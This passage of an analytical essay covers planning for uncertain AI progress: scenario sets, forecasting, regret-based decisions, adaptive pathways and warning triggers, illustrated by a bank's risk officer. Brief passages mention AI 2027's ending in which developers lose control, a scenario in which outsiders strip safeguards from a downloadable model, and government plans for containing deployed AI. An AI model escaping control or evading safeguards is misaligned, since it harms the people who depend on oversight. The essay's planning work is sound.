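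Hobbs and colleagues include a scenario missing from the British set, in which progress in the most advanced systems largely halts. Even their fastest trajectory has no sudden jump. For software tasks, they start with the length of task AI can complete doubling every seven months. If progress continues, that pace holds. If it accelerates, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, so the second takes 6.3 months and the third 5.7. After a year, task length would be about 3.5 times its starting value with acceleration and 3.3 times without it. The gap between the two paths widens gradually and is very large by 2030.

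Progress soon outpaced both curves. GPT-5, released in August 2025, could handle tasks of 137 minutes, and either curve would have reached about four hours by February 2026. The Government Office for Science gives a figure of 12 hours for that month. Part of the gap arose because METR, which runs the test, revised it, raising GPT-5's own result to 214 minutes. Even from that starting point, the curves would have reached only about six and a half hours. A smooth curve leaves out surprises of this kind, although estimates for such long tasks are uncertain and cover only one kind of work at a 50 percent success rate.

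The OECD set is more useful for its variants, in which some skills advance faster than others. In one called Forgetful AI, systems reason much better than today's but still struggle to learn on the job. A bank could write its own variant in which AI progress slows overall but hacking ability jumps.

Özcan and colleagues describe five futures, and the most useful jump for a bank is in the slowest, The Plateau. A bank that read only the future called Take-off would miss it. In The Plateau, progress has almost stopped by 2027, and the leading company makes one last attempt with a training run five times larger than any before it. In one ending, the results are disappointing and investment collapses. In the other, the new model is much more reliable over long tasks. Four months later, a rival releases a comparable model for anyone to download, and by December outsiders have removed its safeguards.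 Automated attacks then overwhelm retailers, logistics networks and local governments.

None of the three organisations gives probabilities for its scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues consider the uncertainty too great, although the experts they consulted mostly expected something between slower and continued progress. The Centre for Future Generations considered adding probabilities but decided against them because it wanted readers to take each scenario seriously on its own. Leaving them out discourages people from reading only the most likely scenario. But readers must then guess the odds themselves, so two departments could use the same scenarios with very different guesses and not know it.

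### A single story and its grade

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows one imaginary AI company month by month. In March 2027 the company has AI that programs better than any human, which speeds up its research so much that it has superintelligence by the end of the year. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the developers slow down and one in which they race ahead and lose control.

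AI 2027 extends the present one period at a time, and was checked against trends, expert comments and about 25 role-playing exercises. This method preserves the jump, because each month has to follow from the last and the reader can see how little time there is to act. Its weakness is that it relies on a single path. If a story has five steps and each has an 80 percent chance given the steps before it, the whole story has only a 33 percent chance. AI 2027 did not claim that its story was more likely than not. The forecasters later explained that they had considered 2027 the single most likely year, but that their median dates were later.

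The story gives dates and numbers, so people can check its predictions. A self-assessment in early 2026 found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the pace in the story, though most of the developments described in words were on track. At that pace, the superhuman programmer would arrive about a year late, in early 2028. The grading was not independent, and one year of results is weak evidence about the later part of the story, where AI speeds up its own development. Still, the other three sets of scenarios contain few claims that anyone could grade this way.

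### Does scenario planning work?

Most people are overconfident about uncertain quantities. When they give ranges that they are 90 percent sure contain the right answers, far more than one answer in ten falls outside. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker tested whether scenarios help by asking business students for such ranges before and after they built scenarios. The ranges tended to widen. That is the right direction for overconfident people, but wider ranges are only better if they contain the right answer more often. Students in a classroom also have less at stake than a bank's directors.

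Scenarios can also distort judgement, because a detailed story often seems more likely than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1982 with 115 participants at a forecasting conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second event can't be more likely, since it is a special case of the first, but the average estimate was 0.47 percent for the invasion followed by a break and 0.14 percent for a break from any cause.

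Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports a similar effect among specialists. Experts on Canada and Japan worked through scenarios for those countries' futures and then judged the probabilities. As they imagined each possibility in more detail, they raised its probability without lowering the others enough, so the totals rose above 100 percent. The most open-minded experts, who usually made better forecasts, inflated their estimates the most.

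The officer's team could easily do the same. It might put the chance of a jump at 10 percent, write three vivid stories about different kinds of jump, and then give each story 10 percent. She can guard against this by asking for the total probability before anyone writes a story, then making the stories' probabilities add up to it. If the stories reveal a path nobody had considered, the team can raise the total, but it should do so deliberately.

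The best evidence from working professionals comes from three field experiments on investment decisions, reported in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2015). Practitioners judged investments before and after using scenarios. Their confidence did not rise or fall overall. They became more favourable to an investment if it proved useful in the scenario they had worked through, and less favourable if it didn't. They also came to prefer flexible options.

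The choice of scenarios therefore matters, because a workshop whose scenarios leave out the jump may strengthen the directors' support for investments that work only when change is gradual. The study measured people's judgements, not how the investments turned out, so it can't show that scenarios led to better decisions.

Abdelwahed and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether scenario planning counters tunnel vision and similar biases. They tried to avoid the workshop's limits by having a computer generate every story that a set of rules allowed. Starting with six countries as they stood in January 2021, the program produced scenarios that put five of the fifteen possible pairs of countries at war. These included all three wars that broke out among the six over the next five years. Five pairs picked at random would include all three only about 2 percent of the time. But the researchers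 wrote the rules in 2026, knowing what had happened, so the result is weaker evidence than a forecast would be. The method also covered the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024.

### Britain's pandemic plan

The British government built its pandemic plans around one scenario, influenza, which for years was at or near the top of its register of national risks. In the 2017 edition, it estimated that an influenza pandemic could infect up to half the population and kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. For other new infectious diseases, it expected at most several thousand cases and about 100 deaths.

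The upper figure for influenza came from a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of an event that planners consider plausible enough to prepare for. In this scenario, half the population would fall ill and 2.5 percent of those would die, or 750,000 people in a population of 60 million. The government assumed in its 2011 pandemic strategy that nobody could stop such a virus from spreading, so it concentrated on coping with the consequences through antiviral drugs, vaccines once available, and arrangements for large numbers of sick and dead.

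Covid-19 was a coronavirus, and none of those drugs worked against it. Several Asian countries slowed its spread by testing people, tracing their contacts and isolating those who might be infected. Britain had no system ready to do this on a large scale, and its planners had not seriously examined the effects of a lockdown. They had some warning from Exercise Alice in February 2016, when health officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, and questions came up about quarantine and contact tracing. The much larger Exercise Cygnus that October was about influenza again.

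The Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, *The Resilience and Preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024), that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". It criticised planners for relying on a single scenario and for focusing on dealing with the effects of a disease instead of preventing its spread. It also found that they had paid too little attention to how one emergency could set off others, and to the people most vulnerable to both the disease and the response. It recommended replacing the single worst case with a wider range of scenarios that also cover prevention, combined risks and long-term effects.

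The influenza planners had already imagined more deaths than Covid-19 caused in Britain, but they had not varied how the disease spread, which determines whether isolation can work. A larger scenario would not have fixed this. The officer could make the same mistake by planning for ever larger ransomware attacks that all end when staff restore the system from backup. A scenario in which attackers break in again after every restoration would test what staff do when backups aren't enough, even if the loss were smaller.

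Preparing for an influenza pandemic still helped where COVID-19 required the same measures. For example, officials had drafted emergency legislation for an influenza pandemic, and it became the basis of the Coronavirus Act in March 2020.

The method for assessing national risks can hide a jump in other ways. A reasonable worst case leaves out anything that assessors consider too unlikely to plan for. In the early 2010s, the published likelihood scale began at 1 in 20,000 over five years, so the chart excluded rarer events. A list needs a cutoff, but one based on likelihood works only if people roughly know the likelihood. Members of the officer's team give likelihoods for a jump that differ by more than a factor of 20.

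The 2023 register also uses short horizons, with likelihood judged over five years for accidents and natural hazards and over two years for malicious attacks. If the yearly chance of a jump is 0.1 percent, the chance over two years is about 0.2 percent, at the edge of the lowest of the register's five bands. Over thirty years it is about 3 percent. A two-year score would be little help to a government that needs ten years to rebuild a system. The register covers AI mainly as a chronic risk, one that builds up over time, though it includes the possibility that AI could also contribute to sudden emergencies.

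### Attaching forecasts to scenarios

Scenarios help people imagine events, and forecasts help them judge which events are becoming more likely. Peter Scoblic and Tetlock proposed combining the two in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020). Planners write several scenarios and identify events that would happen early on the way to each one. They turn these events into questions with a deadline and clear criteria for settling the answer. Forecasters give probabilities and update them, and planners use the answers to track which scenario looks more likely.

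The question "By 30 June, will a freely downloadable model complete the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step network attack?" has a clear answer, unlike "Will AI become dangerous to banks?" It is also the kind of question that tournament forecasters are good at.

A good question has to separate the scenarios. Suppose the officer gives a 10 percent chance to a scenario in which a jump reaches the bank within two years. She thinks a downloadable model would complete the attack by June in 60 percent of the futures where that happens and in 20 percent of the others. If a model succeeds, the chance of her scenario rises to:

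(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 25 percent

If no model succeeds, her estimate falls to about 5 percent. Whether AI companies will raise more money by June might be just as easy to forecast, but if a yes is equally likely in both kinds of future, learning the answer would leave her estimate at 10 percent.

In *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin and colleagues, 2024), the Forecasting Research Institute tested a way to find useful questions. Researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three people with outstanding forecasting records, and collected 75 questions whose answers would change the interviewees' views about the danger from AI. Eight top forecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their own probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. On average, the new questions that would resolve by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two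 forecasting sites.

That is a large difference, but it is based on eight people's predictions of how they would change their minds, and nobody can yet check whether those changes would make their views more accurate. The experiment supports asking specialists which events would change their views before paying forecasters to predict anything. It doesn't show that adding such questions to scenarios helps an organisation prepare better. The officer could try the method cheaply by writing three or four questions for each scenario and recording her team's answers before the results are known.

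## How can a plan be chosen when the odds are unknown?

The officer's team now has scenarios and a few forecasts, but it still disagrees about the chance of a jump. This is a problem for the usual way of planning, which researchers call "predict-then-act", in which planners make a forecast and then choose the plan that would do best if it came true. They may still be arguing about the forecast when the budget is due, and even if they agree, they may choose a plan that works only if the forecast is right.

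The team could instead start with a plan, look for futures in which it would fail, and check whether changing the plan would help prevent those failures. People who strongly disagree about how likely a future is may still agree on a cheap change that prepares for it.

This approach grew out of a dispute at RAND about computer models of combat. In April 1982, as a British task force sailed for the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the war. Everyone knew which forces each side had, but the modellers declined, saying their models were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics wondered what such insight was worth. RAND researchers later found a use for models that can't predict. They ran them many times with different assumptions to learn which ones would make a plan fail.

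### Robust Decision Making

Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe a method called Robust Decision Making. It has four steps, which a team repeats until it settles on a plan:

1. Frame the decision by agreeing on the goals, the possible plans and the uncertainties.
2. Simulate each plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with different assumptions.
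3. Find out what the futures in which a plan fails have in common.
4. Weigh the plans against each other, revise them and test them again.

A robust plan does reasonably well in a wide range of futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one.

RAND used the method with a water agency in Southern California. In its 2005 plan, the agency aimed to meet growing demand by using 75 percent more groundwater and 600 percent more recycled water, but it did not account for climate change. The researchers simulated the plan in 200 futures. It failed in about 120 of them, meaning that the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 percent above the agency's best estimate.

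The analysts had varied six uncertain factors and found that the high costs arose when three changes occurred together: rainfall dropped by at least 10 percent, the share of rain reaching the groundwater fell by at least 3 percent, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected. If only one or two of these happened, the plan would do reasonably well. The agency's managers could therefore concentrate on this specific danger instead of debating climate change in general.

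They then tested a version with the same first steps, in which the agency compared supply with demand every five years and took corrective action if the gap grew too large. This reduced failures from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded recycling and the storage of water from wet years, which left 25. Adding every improvement on the list would have removed almost all the failures, but that plan would have been the hardest to carry out. Lempert and colleagues report that even customers who doubted climate change supported the final plan.

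The researchers chose the range of futures to expose the plan's weaknesses, so the 120 failures don't mean that the plan had a 60 percent chance of failing.

The method can also show that a disagreement depends on one hidden assumption. In 2007 the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government bodies had estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that without it Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied that assumption and 16 other factors over thousands of runs. The guarantee saved taxpayers money under almost any other assumption about what Congress would pay, and Congress renewed it.

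The bank could do a rough version in a spreadsheet. For each future, the team would choose the length of notice, the time a supplier needs for repairs, and the share of payments staff can make by hand, then estimate the loss. If the worst losses all combined short notice with slow repairs, the officer would know to negotiate faster repairs. But the team can test only the dangers it includes in the spreadsheet. If it assumes that backups always work, it won't learn what happens when they fail, no matter how many futures it tests.

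### Comparing plans by regret

After estimating how each plan does in each future, the team still has to choose one. Suppose it considers a jump that would cost an unprepared bank $100 million, much less than the $1 billion jump in earlier examples. The table gives the total loss over five years in millions of dollars, including the cost of preparation.

| Plan | No jump | Gradual change | Jump |
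|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Staged preparation | 10 | 15 | 40 |
| Full mobilisation | 40 | 40 | 30 |

Full mobilisation costs slightly less if there is a jump, because the bank would win customers from rivals that were less prepared.

Almost everyone accepts that a plan should be rejected if another does at least as well in every future and better in at least one. None of these three plans fails that test. Manski (2019) points out in *Econometrics for Decision Making* that there is no clearly best way to choose among plans that pass it.

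One possible rule is to compare the plans by regret, the measure Shell's planners used. After a jump, for example, waiting leads to a loss of 100, while the smallest loss under any plan is 30, so waiting has a regret of 70.

| Plan | No jump | Gradual change | Jump | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 5 | 70 | 70 |
| Staged preparation | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Full mobilisation | 40 | 25 | 0 | 40 |

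The minimax-regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, chooses the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. For the bank, that plan is staged preparation, which costs at most $10 million more than the best plan for whichever future arrives.

A simpler rule is to choose the plan with the smallest worst loss, but this can give too much weight to a disaster that no plan can do much about. Suppose the team adds a catastrophe in which waiting loses $1,000 million, staged preparation $990 million and full mobilisation $985 million. Under the simpler rule, the team would now choose full mobilisation to save $5 million in the catastrophe, though it costs $30 million more than staged preparation if nothing happens. The largest regrets stay at $70 million, $10 million and $40 million, so staged preparation still has the smallest. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax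 decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, compared the two rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely futures. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average cost was 0.329 when minimising regret and 0.343 when minimising the worst cost.

The officer can also ask what someone would have to believe to prefer each plan. Suppose only "no jump" and "jump" are possible, and the chance of a jump during the five years is p. The average losses are:

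- waiting: 100p
- staged preparation: 10 + 30p
- full mobilisation: 40 − 10p

Waiting is best if p is below 1/7, or about 14 percent, and full mobilisation is best if p is above 75 percent. Staged preparation is best in between, so two people who put p at 20 and 70 percent can support the same plan without agreeing on the odds.

Half of the officer's team thinks a jump has a 1 percent chance each year, or about 5 percent over five years. The other half uses a hazard rate of 0.2, which gives 63 percent over five years. Staged preparation becomes better than waiting when the yearly chance is above about 3 percent, so the two halves still disagree about what to do. But they now have to settle only whether the yearly chance is above that threshold.

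A divided team can also compare what each half would lose by accepting the other's plan. By its own figures, the less worried half would lose an average of about $7 million by accepting staged preparation, while the more worried half would lose about $34 million by accepting a plan to wait. This difference helps explain why the team might settle on staged preparation, though it doesn't show which half is right.

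### How added options and scenarios change the choice

The regret rule has a serious weakness, because an option that nobody chooses can change the ranking of the others. Suppose a consultant proposes that the bank build enough spare capacity to take over its rivals' customers after a jump. This expansion would cost $70 million if there were no jump or only gradual change, but leave the bank $20 million better off after a jump. Every other plan's regret after a jump would then be measured against that $20 million gain.

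| Plan | Largest regret before | Largest regret after |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 70 | 120 |
| Staged preparation | 10 | 60 |
| Full mobilisation | 40 | 50 |
| Expansion | – | 70 |

The rule rejects the expansion but now prefers full mobilisation to staged preparation, although neither plan's losses have changed. Decision theorists call this a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms competing for a contract could exploit it. A supplier that wanted the bank to choose full mobilisation could also submit the expansion, knowing the bank would reject it.

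Comparing plans in pairs by their largest regret can give the officer a circular ranking. Suppose that in three possible futures plan A loses 0, 1 and 2, plan B loses 1, 2 and 0, and plan C loses 2, 0 and 1. Then B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C.

Savage later proved that anyone whose choices satisfy a set of reasonable conditions must act as if they had assigned probabilities to the futures. A rule that avoids probabilities will therefore break one of those conditions in some cases. Defenders of minimax regret accept a weaker condition, which says that adding an option shouldn't affect the choice among the existing ones if, in every future, at least one of them does at least as well as the new one. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) bases its version of the rule on a condition of this kind. To use the condition as a check, the officer should remove proposals that the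 bank couldn't or wouldn't carry out, then see whether the answer changes when she leaves out any remaining option that is best in some future.

The choice of scenarios matters at least as much. If the team leaves out the jump, the largest regret is 5 for waiting and 10 for staged preparation, so the rule selects waiting. If the team adds a more severe jump, with losses of 200, 140 and 60 for the three plans, the rule selects full mobilisation.

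Only a few scenarios determine the result, so writing many doesn't remove the problem. Anderson and Zachary show that when a planner chooses n amounts, such as the spending on each of n measures, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the answer. If a bank wrote fifty scenarios to divide its budget between two measures, the split would depend on at most three of them. Anderson and Zachary conclude that planners often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

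One suggestion is to use whatever partial beliefs people share. In the two-future example, suppose the team agrees only that the chance of a jump over five years is at most 50 percent. The highest average regret is then 35 for waiting, 10 for staged preparation and 40 for full mobilisation. If the team agrees that the chance is at most 10 percent, the figure for waiting falls to 7, making it the best choice. It can therefore be worth agreeing on even a rough upper limit.

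Users of Robust Decision Making often count the futures in which a plan's regret stays below an acceptable level, so that one extreme future doesn't determine the choice. The count still depends on which futures they include. In *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, Lempert and Collins (2007) tested three definitions of robustness on a simulated lake that pollution could push past an unknown threshold. The definitions were giving up some performance in the expected case to depend less on assumptions, getting acceptable results in many futures, and keeping options open. All three favoured similar strategies. They found that robust strategies may be better than optimal ones when the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough different options to choose from. A bank that considers only waiting and a $40 million purchase probably has too few options for the method to help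 much.

### Measures worth their cost in every future

A no-regret measure is worth its cost in every future considered. Staged preparation has the lowest maximum regret in the example, but it isn't a no-regret measure because it wastes $10 million if nothing happens.

Practising how to restore systems from backup may qualify. It would cost the bank $1 million a year. If ordinary failures such as floods and faulty updates cost $3 million a year and the practice halves that loss, it saves $1.5 million a year even without a jump. If ordinary failures cost only $1 million a year, it saves $0.5 million, which is less than it costs. The practice may still be a good idea, but the case for it then depends on some chance of a jump, and the officer should say so when she asks for the money.

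Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience is valuable in both mild and severe AI futures. He expects damaging AI incidents to become a normal part of business because firms are adding unpredictable systems to already complex networks. A firm that recovers quickly keeps more of its profit in a mild future, and quick recovery may decide whether it survives a severe one, where incidents spread through suppliers and infrastructure. Jackson adds that firms that adopt AI later but manage its risks better could overtake early adopters.

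His four futures are hypothetical and all assume that AI brings large benefits, so they illustrate the argument but can't establish how much resilience is worth. "Resilience" also covers measures with very different costs. A second data centre and a yearly rehearsal both make the bank more resilient, but the data centre might cost fifty times as much.

### The value of waiting and of being able to expand

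Some measures are useful mainly because they let the bank do more later. Suppose a $40 million system would prevent a $100 million loss if attackers learned to defeat the current one, which the officer thinks has a 25 percent chance of happening. The average loss without the system is $25 million, so buying it now isn't worthwhile. But she could spend $5 million on a small version that the bank could expand for another $38 million once the danger became clear. If the warning always came in time, this would cost an average of:

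5 + 0.25 × 38 = $14.5 million

The chance to expand saves $10.5 million compared with doing nothing, even though the bank would pay $3 million more in total if it eventually needed the whole system. Economists call this an option because the bank buys the ability to expand but doesn't have to use it.

The option's value depends on whether the bank gets enough warning to use it. If the bank gets timely notice only half the time, the average cost rises to about $22 million. If the chance of timely notice is less than about one in three, the small version is no longer worth $5 million. The option is worthless if the jump arrives before the bank can expand the system, so the officer should look for small versions that can be expanded quickly.

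Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied this reasoning to investment in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). If a firm can't recover the money it spends on a factory, building now means giving up the chance to learn more first, so the firm should require more than a bare profit on average. This is a reason to delay the $40 million purchase if the bank will soon know more and waiting would do little harm.

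Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher had applied similar reasoning to the environment in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A developer who floods a valley can't restore it if people later learn that it was worth more intact. The prospect of better information is therefore an extra reason to preserve the valley for now, even for someone indifferent to risk.

The bank's payments desk is a similar case. Suppose that automating it fully would save $1 million a year, worth $20 million at 5 percent interest, but the bank could never rebuild the team that makes payments by hand. There is a 10 percent chance that the bank will turn out to need the team, and not having it would then cost $50 million. Automating now is worth $15 million after subtracting the average loss of $5 million, so it is better than never automating. But if the bank will know within a year whether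 it needs the team, it can wait and automate only if it doesn't. Waiting is worth about $17 million, because the bank loses a year's savings but avoids the $50 million mistake.

Irreversibility can therefore be a reason to delay a purchase, if the money is hard to recover, or to act early, if doing nothing causes permanent damage. Both reasons apply to replacing the bank's encryption, because the bank can't recover the money if the quantum computer never arrives, and can't protect files that an adversary has already recorded. The officer has to compare the two losses and consider how soon she will learn more.

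### Adaptive pathways on the Thames

An adaptive pathway puts several such options in order. Planners start with measures that are useful now, work out the conditions under which each would stop being enough, and identify what could replace it. They delay later choices until they have to make them. Springer's handbook *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* includes adaptive pathways among its five main approaches, alongside Robust Decision Making and Engineering Options Analysis.

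The Environment Agency, which is responsible for flood defence in England, used this approach in its Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published in 2012. London relies on walls, embankments and the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates that has protected the city since the early 1980s. Rising seas will eventually overwhelm these defences, but nobody knows when. The agency might spend billions of pounds on defences London never needed if it built for the highest possible sea level at once, but if it built only for the expected level, it might have to tear down the new defences and start again.

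The planners worked mainly with a rise of about 90 centimetres by 2100, but also used an extreme scenario in which the highest water levels rose by 2.7 metres. They could defend the city by improving the existing walls and barrier, storing floodwater on low-lying land, or building a new barrier farther downstream. They worked out how much of a rise each option could handle, then arranged the options into sequences that started with maintenance and improvements and left the largest projects until later in the century.

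The agency used the extreme scenario to check whether each early step would leave a way to cope if the sea rose by 2.7 metres. It did not raise London's walls by that amount. An embankment passes this test more easily if it has room to be widened, and a sequence of steps fails if it allows houses on the only land suitable for a later barrier. Setting aside that land costs far less than building the barrier now. The agency could therefore plan for an extreme rise without anyone agreeing on its probability or paying for full protection in advance.

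The agency also watches sea level, the condition of the defences and other indicators, so it can bring decisions forward or delay them. Its 2023 update brought forward the deadline for raising riverside defences in inner London by fifteen years, to 2050.

The bank could test its plan in the same way. The officer might start with restoration practice, then design the new login system, and buy it only if the danger grows. She should check this sequence against a jump so large that the new system fails too. If the contract ties the bank to one supplier for ten years, the first steps may leave it no way to respond. A contract that lets the bank replace the login component separately would give it more options.

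Planning for the Thames is easier in one respect, because the sea rises slowly enough for planners to collect decades of measurements. A sudden advance in AI could carry the bank past several stages of its pathway in a month. The early stages therefore have to include whatever the bank would need on the first day of such an advance, such as an offline copy of its records and staff who can make urgent payments by hand.

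### Planning by capability for AI crises

Governments face too many possible AI crises to write a separate plan for each. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, by Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), proposes that governments identify the abilities they would need across many different crises, then build the ones that matter most. Defence planners already work this way. For example, an army that can move supplies over long distances can do so even in a war its planners did not foresee.

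The researchers started with four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, a dangerous concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. To avoid choosing only familiar stories, they varied three yes-or-no features within each kind. For cyberattacks, these were whether someone intended the harm, whether access to the AI was concentrated in a few hands, and whether the AI acted without human approval. With eight combinations for each kind, a full set would have 32 scenarios. The paper gives both 28 and 29 as the number in the pilot library.

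This structure makes the choice of scenarios easier to criticise. Twelve of the 15 scenarios in an American set from the 2000s involved terrorism, which skewed the list of abilities that officials derived from the set. The new set could be skewed too, but anyone can see which features the researchers varied and propose others.

They described each capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing a deployed AI system. For each pairing of a capability with a scenario, they asked three yes-or-no questions, which they call gates. Does the scenario create a need for the capability? Could a competent government improvise it in time? Would the response fail without it? They also scored the capability from 1 to 3 on how much it would help and on how much harm using it would cause.

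The ratings can then support different priorities. The paper applies five decision rules:

| Rule | When a capability counts in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It helps at least partly and doesn't cause severe harm |
| Decisive only | It changes the course of the crisis and doesn't cause severe harm |
| Do no harm | It helps, and using it costs the government only money and effort |
| No substitute | It helps, and the response would fail without it |
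| Worst case | It has no substitute in one of the most severe scenarios |

Getting government institutions to act together ranked near the top under most of the rules, as did coordinating with other countries. The main exception was the "decisive only" rule, under which getting institutions to act together counted in 4 percent of scenarios, compared with 32 percent for containing deployed AI systems. Coordination was useful in many crises but rarely stopped one by itself.

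Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if most rules lead to the same priorities, a government could act before deciding how much risk to accept. But some of the agreement comes from how they built the rules. All five require a capability to be at least partly effective, so a capability that scores well on effectiveness has an advantage under every rule. Their "no-regret" rule is also weaker than the usual meaning of the term, because it doesn't require a capability to be worth what it costs to build and maintain.

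The pilot also found that some crises may require nearly every capability at once. In one loss-of-control scenario, 12 of the 13 capabilities rated were indispensable, so a government that had 11 of them could still fail. If governments buy the most widely useful capabilities first, they may have little protection in such a crisis until their plan is almost complete. In the biological scenarios, by contrast, few capabilities were indispensable, and governments could improvise more of the response.

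These results are provisional. The researchers rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list, no more than twice each, and made the judgements themselves instead of using a panel of outside experts. One person rating all 65 against 28 scenarios would make up to 9,100 judgements. The researchers tried using language models as raters, but acknowledge that someone would first have to check the models against human experts. They also gave every scenario equal weight, so adding five more cyberattacks to the library would make cyber defence look more important.

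The method doesn't show which capabilities a particular government already has. The paper's most practical suggestions need little money and no agreed forecast. A government should decide in advance which institution will lead in each kind of crisis, and check that it has working contacts with AI companies and foreign regulators. The bank could likewise name the person allowed to shut down its payments system and make sure that person can reach the supplier at night.

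### Sorting policies by timeline

A plan may still contain measures that make sense only if powerful AI arrives soon or only if it arrives late. Sarma and colleagues separate these from policies that would be useful on any timeline. Their examples of the latter for governments are technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, tracking of AI progress and forums for international cooperation, all of which would help whether transformative AI arrived in 2030, in 2050 or through a different technology.

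The case for strict safety rules that take effect almost immediately depends on a short AI timeline, while the case for waiting to see how AI affects jobs before helping workers depends on a long one. Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to state these assumptions and reconsider the policies when the evidence changes.

The arguments for and against preparing early also affect how much weight governments should give to short timelines. A country caught unprepared could fall behind better-prepared rivals. But hasty regulation could favour large companies that can afford to comply, and limits on openly available models could leave a few laboratories with most of the power.

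The case for preparing for early change is strongest for measures that would still be useful if the change came late. Skilled staff remain useful for decades, but a strict rule introduced twenty years too early may be a burden without building anything of lasting value.

For security, Sarma and colleagues recommend assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines, because missing a dangerous capability would be far worse than building testing facilities too early. They would base help for workers on observed changes in employment, provided that governments build the retraining and benefit systems beforehand. Waiting for mass unemployment before designing those systems would work only if the change were slow.

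The officer can sort her own budget the same way. Restoration practice would be useful on any timeline if ordinary failures are costly enough. Freezing every product launch would make sense only if a jump were likely within months and the freeze would reduce the damage.

The new login systems fall between these. They cost about $6 million a year, so if they prevented all of a $1 billion loss, they would be worth buying whenever the yearly chance of that loss was above 0.6 percent. If restoration practice already halves the loss, the chance would have to be above 1.2 percent. The officer should put that figure beside the $40 million in her proposal, so the directors know how likely they would have to think the loss is to approve it.

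## Which signals should trigger action?

The directors may decide that the loss is too unlikely to justify the login systems today, but they can agree now on what would change their minds. A signpost is a quantity the bank watches because it shows which future is becoming more likely. One candidate is the average number of steps the best freely downloadable model completes in the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step network attack. A trigger is a value of the signpost at which the bank starts an action agreed in advance. For example, the bank might add staff to its night shift once the average reaches 24 steps.

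Sarma and colleagues advise tying security measures to what AI systems have been shown to do, instead of waiting until many people use them. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if its developer never sells it. The bank could wait for a successful attack on another bank, which would be better evidence of danger but might leave it only days to respond. Test results usually come earlier, but they are weaker evidence because criminals also need access to the model and a way into the bank.

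### When a warning is worth acting on

Meteorologists have a rule for deciding whether to act on an uncertain forecast, known as the cost-loss rule. Suppose a measure costs C and would prevent a loss of L if a jump came, and the chance of a jump is p. Acting costs C whatever happens. Not acting costs pL on average, so the bank should act when:

p > C/L

The officer used this rule to set her 0.6 percent threshold for the login systems. If the loss could end the bank, she might act at a somewhat lower probability than the rule gives.

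She can use the same rule to decide how to respond to an alarm. Suppose the chance of a jump in any quarter is 2 percent. An alarm sounds at the start of 90 percent of the quarters in which a jump occurs, but also at the start of 10 percent of the quiet ones. In 1,000 quarters, she should expect:

| | Jump | No jump | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| No alarm | 2 | 882 | 884 |
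| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

After an alarm, the chance of a jump is 18 in 116, or about 16 percent. About five alarms in six are false, even though the alarm catches 90 percent of jumps, because there are 49 quiet quarters for every one with a jump.

The alarm is still useful. Suppose the bank can respond by adding night staff and checking unusual payments by hand for a quarter, which costs $0.5 million and would prevent a loss of $10 million. The cost is 5 percent of the loss, so the bank should act on a 16 percent chance. Over the 1,000 quarters, it would spend $58 million responding to 116 alarms and prevent losses of $180 million. Suspending instant online payments for a quarter might cost $50 million, or 50 percent of the $100 million loss it would prevent. If the bank did that after every alarm, it would spend $5.8 billion to prevent losses of $1.8 billion.

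The bank should therefore set low thresholds for cheap steps that it can reverse, and high thresholds for expensive ones. A false alarm does less damage when the bank can undo its response. Night staff can return to their normal shifts at the end of the quarter, but if the bank closes a business line, its customers may never come back. The rule leaves out the risk that staff will stop taking alarms seriously if false ones are frequent.

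In a quarter without an alarm, the chance of a jump falls to 2 in 884, or about 0.2 percent. The alarm therefore affects the decision only for measures with a ratio between about 0.2 and 16 percent. The bank should keep measures below that range in place all the time and wait for better evidence before taking those above it.

A second alarm could provide that evidence. If two alarms of this quality err independently and both sound, the chance of a jump is 62 percent, which is enough to justify suspending payments. If both rely on the same benchmark, the second adds no evidence. Sarma and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect signals, such as the length of task that AI can finish alone, scores on privately held tests, and researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them.

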